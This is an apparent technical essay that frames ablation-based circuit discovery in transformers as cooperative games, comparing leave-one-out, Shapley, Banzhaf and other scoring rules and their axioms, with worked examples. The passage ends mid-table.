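# Ablation choices in circuit discovery as cooperative games: coalition distributions and value concepts

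## An ablation experiment as a cooperative game

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a trained neural network by working out what its internal parts compute. Much of it is circuit discovery, in which a researcher picks one narrow behaviour of a model and looks for the small set of parts that produces it. The usual method is ablation, where the researcher disables some parts, runs the model again and measures how much the behaviour changes. Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can achieve together and how to credit each player for the joint result. It describes ablation experiments exactly, with parts of the network as the players. This description is useful when two ablation experiments on the same model give different answers about which parts matter, because it helps to locate the source of the difference.

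### Circuits and the indirect object task

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these components connect. Every head and every MLP takes its input from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. The heads within a layer work independently, and their outputs add up.

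Because of that sum, a head in layer 9 receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly as well as through the layers in between. We can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. A circuit is a part of this graph responsible for some behaviour.

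The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". John occurs twice and Mary once, so a model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other. The researchers mainly measure success by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score the model computes for each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. The logit difference averages 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. At that value, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since e^3.56 ≈ 35.

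The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate Token heads detect that a name has occurred before. S-Inhibition heads (S for the subject, here John) use this signal to reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and Name Mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Surprisingly, two heads make the right answer less likely.

### Removing a component

We can test whether a head matters by removing it from the model. Because a head always adds some vector to the residual stream, removing it means replacing its output with another vector. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation uses the head's output on another prompt. These replacements affect the model differently, but each defines what it means for a head to be absent.

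Resample ablation, also called activation patching, uses a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that differs only in the detail under study. Wang and colleagues corrupt the prompt by using three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", which keeps the grammar but leaves no single right answer. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a procedure in which the experimenter runs the model on one prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the other prompt while overwriting a chosen activation with the stored one. The experimenter observes how the output changes and repeats the process for every component of interest. The experiment is called noising when corrupted activations are put into a clean run, and denoising when clean activations are put into a corrupted run.

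A patching result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt keeps both names in place but makes Mary the giver, patching traces the identity and position of the indirect object. If it changes every name, patching can detect any component relevant to the task.

### Players, coalitions and values

A cooperative game consists of a set N of players and a function v that assigns a number to every subset of N, called a coalition. A common example is a firm, where the players are employees and v gives the profit each group of them would make. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods for explaining a model's predictions can each be read as a cooperative game, although few of them had drawn on game theory. These methods all withhold some of the model's input features. The players can also be internal components. In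 *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), they are a network's units, and a coalition's value is the network's performance with only those units working.

For the IOI task, the players are attention heads, and the coalition S is the set of heads left intact. Then v(S) is the average logit difference when the heads in S run normally and the removal rule supplies the outputs of the others. Wang and colleagues define this quantity to test their circuit, using a head at a particular token position as the unit. The whole model has v(N) = 3.56. The circuit alone, with every head outside it mean-ablated, scores 0.46 lower, so it keeps 87 per cent of the model's performance. This measures faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the full model.

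An intact head applies its usual weights, but its input changes when earlier heads are absent. In GPT-2 small, some heads take over the copying of names once the Name Movers are gone. Wang and colleagues call these heads Backup Name Movers, and found that knocking out all three Name Movers at once lowers the logit difference by only 5 per cent. Input features are simpler, because withholding one does not change the others.

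The marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the metric when i joins. A component has one marginal contribution for each coalition of the other players, which for a single head among the 144 in GPT-2 small makes 2^143, or about 10^43. To get from there to one score per component, a researcher has to average:

score(i) = Σ p_i(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all S that do not contain i.

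The weights p_i(S) are non-negative and sum to 1. They form the coalition distribution, which gives the probability of each set S of other intact components in the average for i. The leave-one-out value puts all the weight on the coalition of all other components, so only i is removed. The add-one-in value puts it all on the empty coalition, so only i is present. The Shapley value spreads the weight over all coalitions. A network with all its heads ablated may still have a nonzero logit difference, but this does not affect these values because an additive constant in v cancels out of every difference.

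*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for teams of language-model agents, except that S is the set of altered agents. Taking the complement of S and reversing the sign converts one version to the other.

### Five decisions in one experiment

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into an ablation experiment, besides the metric. No two of the seven earlier circuit studies they compared made all six choices the same way. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that changing the ablation method alone can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

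In game terms, an ablation experiment involves five decisions: who the players are, what it means for a player to be absent, which metric to use, how to weight coalitions, and whether to measure marginal contributions or approximate them. The players, absence and metric together define v, and the coalition weights define p. Approximation changes neither, and affects only how close the reported number comes to the score that v and p imply. The six choices of Miller and colleagues fall under these decisions as follows.

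| Choice | Examples | Place in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | heads, neurons, sparse features | players |
| Component type | nodes, edges, whole paths | players |
| Token positions | all, or specific ones | players |
| Replacement value | zero, mean, noise, another input | what absence means |
| Direction | corrupt a clean run, restore a corrupted one | coalitions, and also what an intact component receives |
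| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it | coalitions |

Researchers have chosen players of very different sizes. Conmy and colleagues use edges. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses the query, key and value inputs of a single head as three players, and computes a coalition's value by running the head with clean activations in some of these channels and corrupted ones in the rest. Components that are not players are part of the game's rules. For instance, Wang and colleagues never intervene on MLPs, so the MLPs run in every coalition and receive no score.

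The choice of players can greatly change a head's measured contribution. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) first takes ten heads of the IOI circuit as players. Head 8.6, an S-Inhibition head (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero), adds 0.47 to the logit difference when it joins the empty coalition. With 26 heads as players, it adds only 0.02. This is probably because the sixteen extra heads are always active in the smaller game, where 8.6 can interact with them, but are ablated in the empty coalition of the larger game.

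The choice of metric can also determine whether a component appears helpful or harmful. Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), mostly compares the ablated model with the full one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. A smaller divergence is better, so v has to be its negative. The divergence is zero for the full model and never below zero, so v(N) − v(N without i) cannot be negative for any component. When Wang and colleagues patched the direct effect on the output of either of the two heads that push against the right name, the logit difference rose, so by that metric the heads are harmful. Under the divergence, any change these heads make to the model's predictions counts in their favour, because losing it would take the output further from the full model's.

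Measuring each v(S) takes at least one run of the model per prompt. Aghilar and colleagues ran all 1,024 coalitions of ten heads in about 21 minutes on a single processor, but doing the same for 144 heads is infeasible. One alternative is to sample coalitions, which keeps each tested difference exact but leaves some coalitions untested. Another is attribution patching, which estimates the difference from gradients instead of measuring it. Seth and colleagues describe it as covering every edge in a single forward and backward pass, but the estimate can be wrong.

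### Where the coalition distribution comes from

Mean ablation and resample ablation are removal rules. They determine what the model receives in place of an absent component, so they affect v in the formula but do not set the coalition distribution. The weights p in that distribution depend on which other components are intact while the researcher tests the one in question.

The correction follows from the formula alone, and circuit research supports it in practice. Wang and colleagues used one removal rule, mean ablation over three-name prompts, for all their knockouts. With it they evaluated very different coalitions: the model without its Name Movers, the circuit on its own, and the circuit with random subsets of its heads removed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe patching one component at a time to explore a model and patching many at once to confirm a circuit, and the replacement values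 don't determine which of these to do.

Aghilar and colleagues provide the cleanest numbers, since their ten-head game varies the coalition while keeping the metric and the removal rule, mean ablation, fixed. The marginal contribution of head 8.6 ranges from 0.32 to 1.82, a more than fivefold difference, depending on which of the other nine heads are intact. (They define v as the negative logit difference, a loss, so the figures here have the sign reversed.) Their terminology shows how easy it is to overlook the coalition. They call a head's gain over the empty coalition its "activation-patching score", whereas the usual one-at-a-time sweep over a clean run removes each head from the full model, with all the other heads intact.

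The gap is sometimes smaller. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) uses a game with eight attention heads as players and training-set means as the main substitutes, which is small enough to evaluate all 256 coalitions. Scores from ablating one head at a time correlate with the exact Shapley values at r = 0.84. This is fair agreement, but each set of scores leaves about 29 per cent of the variance in the other unexplained.

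A complete ablation protocol determines a coalition distribution. For example, mean-ablating each head in turn and leaving everything else alone puts all the weight on the coalition of all other heads. ACDC's distribution is less obvious. The algorithm works backwards from the output and permanently deletes an edge whenever the deletion worsens the metric by less than a set threshold. It therefore tests each edge with all the edges it has not yet deleted still in place, and the order of testing affects which coalitions occur. A reader who knows only that a study used resample ablation knows roughly what absence meant in it, but not which other components were switched on.

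### A four-component example

A small artificial game makes it possible to compare scoring methods with exact arithmetic. Four components A, B, C and D sit side by side in one layer, so that none of them affects what another outputs. The metric is on a scale where the intact model has the value 1:

v(S) = 0.6 if A and C are both in S, plus 0.4 if B or D (or both) is in S.

A and C are useful only together. B and D are duplicates, so either one is enough. The two pairs correspond to the AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda use to explain patching. They suggest that in real transformers an AND gate can appear as a later head that depends on an earlier one, and an OR gate as a head with a backup. The formula for v already includes the removal rule and the metric, so two exact scores for the same component can differ here only if their coalition distributions differ.

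Some of the sixteen values are:

| Coalition S | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0.4 |
| B, D | 0.4 |
| A, C | 0.6 |
| A, B, D | 0.4 |
| A, B, C | 1.0 |
| A, B, C, D | 1.0 |

When A joins {B, D}, the value stays at 0.4, so A's marginal contribution to that coalition is 0. When A joins {B, C, D}, the value rises from 0.4 to 1.0, so A's marginal contribution is 0.6.

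## Value concepts and the axioms that separate them

In the four-component example, A can join eight coalitions of the other components. It adds 0.6 to the four that contain C and nothing to the other four, so a single score for A could be anything from 0 to 0.6, depending on how the eight coalitions are weighted. A value concept is a rule that takes any game v and returns one score for each component. Game theorists compare these rules by which axioms, or general properties, they satisfy.

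### Six scoring rules

In the formulas below, n is the number of components, s is the number of components in the coalition S, and each sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

| Value concept | Score of component i |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | v(N) − v(N without i) |
| Add-one-in | v({i}) − v(∅) |
| Single-order marginal vector | v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P), where P holds the components before i in a fixed order |
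| Shapley | Σ s!(n − s − 1)!/n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] |
| Banzhaf | Σ 1/2^(n−1) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] |
| Weighted Banzhaf | Σ q^s (1 − q)^(n−1−s) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] |

To compute a single-order marginal vector, we start from the fully ablated model, switch the components on one at a time in a fixed order, and credit each with the resulting change in the metric. In the four-component game, the order A, B, C, D gives A 0, B 0.4, C 0.6 and D 0. The reverse order gives A 0.6, B 0, C 0 and D 0.4. The Shapley value is the average of these vectors over all n! orders. Its factor s!(n − s − 1)!/n! is the share of orders in which the components before i are exactly the members of S.

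The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting power. It weights all 2^(n−1) coalitions of the other components equally, as if a fair coin decided whether each one stays intact. The weighted version uses a biased coin that keeps each component intact with probability q.

The Shapley and Banzhaf formulas are similar, but they correspond to very different experiments on a large model. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) express such values as a weight on each coalition size, shared equally among the coalitions of that size. With n players, the Shapley value gives every size from 0 to n − 1 the same weight, 1/n, while the Banzhaf value weights the sizes by a binomial distribution. If the players are the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, about 95 per cent of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions of 60 to 83 other heads, and the nearly intact model contributes almost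 nothing to the average. The Shapley value gives the coalition of all 143 other heads a weight of 1/144, or 0.7 per cent.

### Five axioms

Linearity means that the score for a weighted sum of games is the same weighted sum of the scores for each game. In the IOI task, the logit of "Mary" and the logit of "John" each define a game. Under a linear rule, a head's score for the logit difference is its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Its score on an average over prompts is likewise the average of its scores on the individual prompts. The probability of "Mary" is not a linear function of the logits, so scores for the logits do not add up to a score for the probability.

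A null player doesn't change the value of any coalition it joins, and under the null player axiom its score is zero. The condition is strict, so a backup head that acts only after several other heads have been removed isn't a null player, even if removing it from the intact model has no effect. Some theorems use the slightly stronger dummy player axiom, under which a component that adds the same amount to every coalition it joins has that amount as its score.

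Symmetry requires two components to have equal scores if they are interchangeable, meaning that any coalition containing neither would gain the same amount from adding either one. In the running example, A and C are interchangeable, and so are B and D. Two heads in a trained model will rarely match exactly, so in practice the axiom mostly rules out scores that depend on something arbitrary, like the order in which an algorithm visits the heads.

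Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between the intact model and the fully ablated one, so each score is a share of the behaviour. The literature on integrated gradients, a gradient-based attribution method, calls this property completeness. Circuit researchers use that word in an unrelated sense, for a circuit that contains every component that matters, including backups. Game theorists usually set v(∅) = 0, but the value of a fully ablated network need not be zero. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the axioms without that assumption.

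Under monotonicity, a component that never lowers the metric when it joins a coalition cannot have a negative score, and one that never raises it cannot have a positive score. A rule without this property could label a head harmful even if no ablation would show it doing harm.

| Value concept | Linearity | Null player | Symmetry | Efficiency | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
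| Add-one-in | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Single-order marginal vector | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Banzhaf | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Weighted Banzhaf | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

A "no" in the table means that at least one game breaks the axiom. All six rules satisfy linearity, null player and monotonicity because they average marginal contributions with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Symmetry also needs weights that depend only on coalition size. A fixed order breaks symmetry. For example, the order A, B, C, D gives A a score of 0 and C a score of 0.6, even though A and C are interchangeable.

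A fixed order guarantees efficiency. Each component's score is the value just after its turn minus the value just before, so when the scores are added, the intermediate values cancel and leave v(N) − v(∅). *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) uses this telescoping sum to show that every average over orders is efficient, whatever the probabilities of the orders. Leave-one-out does not guarantee efficiency. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with three players who are worth 1 together and 0 in any smaller group. Removing any one player reduces the value from 1 to 0, so each player scores 1 and the scores total 3 instead of 1.

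### What the axioms single out

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies linearity, null player, symmetry and efficiency. For any non-empty coalition T, the unanimity game on T is worth 1 when all members of T are present and 0 otherwise. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, plus a constant, so by linearity the scores in unanimity games determine the scores in every game. Components outside T are null players, so they score 0. Those inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all score the same. Efficiency makes the scores sum to 1, so each member of T scores one over the size of T.

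Robert Weber's 1988 theorem, restated in *A Note on Multinomial Probabilistic Values* (Carreras and Puente, 2017), starts from fewer axioms. Any rule that satisfies linearity, the dummy player axiom and monotonicity must be a weighted average of marginal contributions, with uniquely determined weights. The general formula for an ablation score, with its coalition distribution p, is thus the only form compatible with these three axioms. Weber also proved that adding efficiency leaves only averages over orders of the players.

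Symmetry without efficiency leads elsewhere. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, characterised the rules that satisfy linearity, symmetry, monotonicity and a weaker relative of the dummy axiom, for games of every finite size at once. These rules are the semivalues. Each one corresponds to exactly one probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and the coalition weights are

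p(S) = ∫ t^s (1 − t)^(n−1−s) dξ(t),

where ξ is that distribution. The Shapley value belongs to the uniform distribution and is the only efficient semivalue.

On a fixed set of components, any weights that depend only on coalition size satisfy the axioms. For the axioms to hold at every finite size at once, the weights must also be consistent across sizes, so that adding a component that never does anything leaves the other scores unchanged. For example, scoring each of three components by its average contribution when exactly one of the other two is intact is symmetric, but it isn't a semivalue. A semivalue with these weights would require 2t(1 − t) to average 1 under some distribution of t, but it never exceeds 1/2. Keeping exactly half of the other heads intact therefore differs from keeping each one intact with probability one half, although the difference is small when there are many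 heads.

One of the two proofs by Dubey and his co-authors explains where the interval comes from. It uses an endless sequence of other components, each either intact or not. Symmetry makes their order irrelevant, so by de Finetti's theorem the sequence behaves as if someone first drew a number t and then made each component intact independently with probability t. Rules that have to work for models of any size can therefore differ only in the distribution of t.

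*Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games* (Weber, 1979) gives another picture of the same result. Every component other than i takes a uniformly random position between 0 and 1, and i joins the components that come before it. If i's position is also uniformly random, the components arrive in random order and i's score is its Shapley value. If i's position is fixed at 1/2, the score is its Banzhaf value. Each component's Banzhaf score therefore assumes that its own position is fixed and all the others are random. These assumptions can't hold for every component at once, which is why the Banzhaf scores may not sum to v(N) − v(∅).

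Rescaling the Banzhaf scores to the right total can give badly unstable results. Weber gives the example of a voting game with a quota of 55, where three large voters hold about 40, 30 and 20 votes and a great many small voters share the remaining 10. The rescaled scores give nearly everything to the small voters when the largest voter has exactly 40 votes, but nearly everything to the three large voters when that voter has slightly more or less.

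Linearity is the axiom with the least obvious justification. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced it with strong monotonicity. Under this axiom, if a component's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, its score must be at least as large too. For instance, a head that contributes more to every coalition after fine-tuning than before could not get a lower score. Only the Shapley value satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency. Ordinary monotonicity is too weak to single out the Shapley value in this way. Li and colleagues prove that the egalitarian least core, a nonlinear rule that chooses scores by solving an optimisation problem, also satisfies ordinary monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency.

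These theorems require the axioms to hold for all games, whereas a researcher has one model and one task. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms need to hold only for games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the original game. A subgame here is the same ablation experiment with some components permanently removed. Uniqueness therefore does not depend on unrelated hypothetical networks, but this result does not settle whether circuit researchers should want the axioms.

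### Semivalues through one number

The distribution on [0, 1] has a direct experimental meaning, which is easiest to see by calculus. Suppose that each component j is intact with probability x_j, independently of the others. The expected value of the metric is

f(x) = Σ v(S) · Π x_j (over j in S) · Π (1 − x_j) (over j not in S), summed over all S.

Owen (1972) introduced this function in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*. It is linear in each variable separately and equals v at the corners of the cube, where every x_j is 0 or 1.

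To isolate component i, let S now stand for the random set of other intact components. With probability x_i component i is there as well, so

f(x) = x_i · E[v(S ∪ {i})] + (1 − x_i) · E[v(S)].

Differentiating with respect to x_i gives

∂f/∂x_i = E[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

This derivative is i's average marginal contribution, and it does not depend on x_i. If every other component is intact with the same probability q, a particular coalition S of size s has probability q^s (1 − q)^(n−1−s), so the derivative is the weighted Banzhaf value, denoted score_i(q).

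At q = 1 all other components are intact and score_i(q) is the leave-one-out value. At q = 0 all others are removed, which gives the add-one-in value. At q = 1/2 it is the Banzhaf value, as Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, showed. For the Shapley value we average over q from 0 to 1, because

∫ q^s (1 − q)^(n−1−s) dq = s!(n − s − 1)!/n!,

which is the Shapley weight. The same picture also gives another proof of efficiency. The sum of score_i(q) over all components is the rate at which f changes as every x_j rises together. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives f at the corner (1, …, 1) minus f at the corner (0, …, 0), or v(N) − v(∅).

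Carreras and Puente study the multinomial values, which give each component its own q but lose symmetry. These values cover experiments that hold part of the network fixed, like the ten-head game of Aghilar and colleagues. In terms of their 26-head game, head 8.6's add-one-in score among the ten is the slope of f at the corner of the cube where the other nine heads are at 0 and the sixteen extra heads are at 1.

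### The scores of the running example

In the four-component game, A and C are both intact with probability x_A x_C, and at least one of B and D is intact with probability x_B + x_D − x_B x_D. Hence

f(x) = 0.6 x_A x_C + 0.4 (x_B + x_D − x_B x_D).

The slope for A is 0.6 x_C, and the slope for B is 0.4(1 − x_D). With a common q, A and C each score 0.6q, and B and D each score 0.4(1 − q).

| Value concept | A | B | C | D | Total |
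|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in (q = 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Weighted Banzhaf (q = 0.4) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Banzhaf (q = 1/2) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Leave-one-out (q = 1) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Shapley | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Order A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |

The ranking of A and B flips at q = 0.4. Someone who removes components one at a time from the intact model will conclude that A and C produce the behaviour and that B and D are irrelevant. Someone who restores them one at a time to a fully ablated model will conclude the reverse, even with the same metric, the same removal rule and no measurement error.

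Leave-one-out counts the 0.6 from A and C twice and misses the 0.4 from B and D, so its values total 1.2. Add-one-in counts the 0.4 twice and misses the 0.6, so its values total 0.8.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values coincide here because the scores are linear in q, and the average of a linear function over an interval is its value at the midpoint. The two differ once there are three duplicate components. Let v(S) = 1 if at least one of the three is intact and 0 otherwise. A component contributes only when both others are absent, so its score is (1 − q)². Averaging this score over q from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, 1/3, and setting q = 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, 1/4. The Shapley scores total 1 and the Banzhaf scores total 3/4. Leave-one-out gives every component 0, although the three together account for everything the model does.

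Averaging can also hide an effect. Naudot and colleagues consider a three-player game in which the empty and full coalitions are worth 0 and every other coalition is worth 1. If each of the other players is present independently with probability q, a player's score is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q. The score falls from +1 when the player is alone (q = 0) to −1 when it joins both others (q = 1), but its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 0.

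Nagarajan and colleagues report a milder form of this in image classifiers, where the players are parts of the image rather than the network. In one experiment they put a red marker on all the dog pictures and some of the cat pictures, which associated the marker with dogs. Features like this marker lower the score of the correct class when added to an otherwise complete image. Their average contribution fell almost linearly as more of the image became visible. Whenever average contributions fall with coalition size, score_i(q) falls with q, so the leave-one-out value is the lowest on the curve and the add-one-in value is the highest.

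### Interactions

Writing a game as a sum of unanimity games tells us why these curves bend and cross. The coefficient of the unanimity game on T is the Harsanyi dividend of T, after the economist John Harsanyi:

d(T) = Σ (−1)^(t−r) v(R), summed over all subsets R of T, where t and r are the sizes of T and R.

The dividend of a single component is v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair it is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), the part of the pair's value that neither component accounts for alone. For a larger set S it is v(S) minus v(∅) and the dividends of all smaller nonempty subsets of S. A set of two or more components interacts when its dividend isn't zero.

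The running example has four nonzero dividends. B and D have 0.4 each, the pair {A, C} has 0.6, and the pair {B, D} has −0.4, which corrects for counting the duplicates twice. The four dividends add up to 1.0, the value of the intact model.

Scoring rules differ only in how they distribute the dividends. In the unanimity game on T, a member of T contributes exactly when the other t − 1 members are intact, which has probability q^(t−1). By linearity,

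score_i(q) = Σ d(T) q^(t−1), summed over all T that contain i.

For A this gives 0.6q, and for B it gives 0.4 − 0.4q, as before. The rules compare as follows.

| Value concept | What a member of T receives from d(T) |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | all of it |
| Add-one-in | nothing, unless T has one member |
| Banzhaf | 1/2^(t−1) of it |
| Shapley | 1/t of it |
| Single-order marginal vector | all of it if the member comes last in T, otherwise nothing |

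The Shapley and Banzhaf values both give each component half of a pairwise interaction, so they can differ only when three or more components interact. Pairwise interactions also make a component's average contribution change linearly with coalition size, because the chance that a given partner is present grows in proportion to that size. Pairwise interactions alone would therefore produce the near-linear curves that Nagarajan and colleagues report, though interactions among three or more components could also produce them if their effects cancel out.

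The sign of an interaction, and the sets of components it is assigned to, depend on whether one starts from the ablated or the intact model. Dividends build up from the fully ablated model. One can also start from the intact model and measure the damage from removing a set, w(S) = v(N) − v(N without S), which Il Idrissi and colleagues call the dual game. In the dual of the running example, removing A does 0.6 damage and removing C as well adds none, while removing B and D does 0.4 damage only if both are removed. The duplicates B and D now look like partners, and the partners A and C look like duplicates. Leave-one-out in one game is add-one-in in the other, but the Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same in both. So anyone who calls two heads "synergistic" or "redundant" needs to specify which state of the model they measured from.

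### When all averages agree

A game is additive if there are fixed numbers a_i such that v(S) equals v(∅) plus the sum of a_i over the members of S. Equivalently, the game has no interactions. All weighted averages of marginal contributions agree on a game exactly when it is additive, which follows from the definitions.

If the game is additive, component i adds the same amount, a_i, to every coalition it joins. Any average of these contributions is a_i, so every rule gives i the score a_i.

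Now suppose that all the rules agree. They include the single-order marginal vectors, one for each order of the components. For any component i and any coalition S without it, some order starts with the members of S and continues with i. In that order, i's score is its marginal contribution to S. Since the scores from all orders agree, i contributes the same amount, a_i, to every such coalition. Building any coalition from the empty one, one member at a time, therefore gives a value of v(∅) plus the sum of its members' a_i, so the game is additive.

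So if two exact ablation scores for the same component differ when the players, the removal rule and the metric are the same, that component interacts with others. Head 8.6, whose marginal contribution varied widely in the ten-head game, must interact with at least one of the other nine heads. Any weighting of coalitions gives a component a score between its smallest and largest marginal contributions, which limits how far two scores can differ.

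For a game with interactions, a vector of scores is a kind of additive approximation. Li and colleagues recall a theorem that makes this precise for semivalues such as Shapley and Banzhaf. If we fit an additive game to v by weighted least squares, leaving out the empty and full coalitions, the fitted a_i equal the semivalue scores up to a constant shared by all components, so both rank the components identically. The choice of semivalue only changes which coalitions get the most weight in the fit.

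The proof requires the single-order vectors because agreement among all semivalues, including leave-one-out, add-one-in, Banzhaf and Shapley, isn't enough. A counterexample has four components in a ring, where the four neighbouring pairs have dividends of +1, −1, +1 and −1 in turn and every other dividend is zero. Each component belongs to one positive and one negative pair. Any semivalue gives both pairs the same weight q, so every component scores q − q = 0, even though one neighbouring pair alone is worth 1 and the next is worth −1. Switching the components on in order around the ring, starting with a positive pair, gives scores of 0, 1, −1 and 0, which reveals the interactions.

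Four is the smallest number of components for which this can happen. With three, a constant score for every component forces all the interactions to be zero. It can happen in many more ways in larger games because, as Carreras and Puente note, the semivalues for n players span a space of only n dimensions, while the space of games with v(∅) = 0 has 2^n − 1 dimensions.

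## What absence means: zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

So far the game v has stayed fixed while the weights on its coalitions changed. Changing the removal rule changes v itself, so two researchers who use the same heads, prompts and coalition weights can still be scoring different games.

### Six removal rules

Let A_i(x) be the output of component i when the model runs on the prompt x. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) compare six rules for replacing A_i(x) when i is absent. In the table, X′ is a random prompt from the same task, and π(x) is the corrupted prompt matched to x.

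| Removal rule | What replaces A_i(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the average of A_i(X′) over all X′ |
| Resample | A_i(X′) for one X′ drawn independently of x |
| Counterfactual | A_i(π(x)) |
| Counterfactual mean | the average of A_i(π(X′)) over all X′ |
| Optimal | the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss |

Terminology varies between papers, and many researchers also use "resample ablation" for the counterfactual rule. The mean ablation that Wang and colleagues applied to the IOI circuit is the counterfactual-mean rule, because they averaged over three-name prompts.

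Li and Janson call a rule total if the replacement is statistically independent of x, and partial otherwise. Counterfactual ablation is the only partial rule in the table. The prompt π(x) usually shares most of its words with x, so the replacement can still carry useful information about x.

### The average activation and the average output

A game with one component isolates the effect of the removal rule. The component can join only the empty coalition, so every value concept gives it the same score, v(N) − v(∅). Any difference in its score must therefore come from v.

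Suppose the component's output a is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, and the metric is a². The intact model scores 1. Mean ablation sets a to 0, so the metric falls to 0 and the loss is 1. Resample ablation sets a to +1 or −1, so the metric stays at 1 and the loss is 0. The component conveys only a sign, which the metric ignores. Mean ablation still lowers the metric because it gives the later computation a value, 0, that no prompt produces.

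*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how later layers compensate for ablated ones, distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts the average activation, from resample ablation, which averages the effects of many different insertions. A single random draw therefore gives only a noisy estimate of the resample value.

For the metric a², the resample value exceeds the mean-ablation value by the variance of a, which is the average of a² minus the square of the average of a. More generally, Jensen's inequality implies that the resample value is at least as high as the mean-ablation value when the metric is convex in the replaced activation, and at most as high when it is concave. The two values are equal when the metric is linear in that activation.

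Zero and mean ablation give the same result in this example only because the component's average output is 0. If the component outputs 1 or 3 instead, the intact model scores 5 on average. Zero ablation lowers the average score by 5, mean ablation lowers it by 1 (to 2² = 4), and resample ablation leaves it unchanged. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which examines attention heads in reasoning models, explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into its average over prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

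### One source prompt or several

When two or more components are absent, their resampled replacements can all come from one shared source prompt, or each can be drawn independently.

A model has two components with outputs a and b, and the metric is a × b. On half of the prompts a = b = +1, and on the other half a = b = −1, so the intact model always scores 1. If only a is absent, its replacement matches b half of the time, and the metric averages 0. The same holds if only b is absent. If both are absent and their replacements come from the same prompt, the replacements always match, so v(∅) = 1. If the replacements come from independently drawn prompts, they match half of the time, so v(∅) = 0.

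The leave-one-out value is 1 − 0 = 1 for each component in both versions. The Shapley value averages the component's marginal contributions to the empty coalition and to the other component:

- shared source: ½(0 − 1) + ½(1 − 0) = 0
- independent sources: ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½

So removing one component at a time gives the same results whichever sources are chosen, but the Shapley value depends completely on that choice. The other rules fit into the same table. For counterfactual ablation, the matched prompt is one with the opposite sign.

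| Removal rule | a and b intact | One intact | None intact | Leave-one-out (each) | Shapley (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
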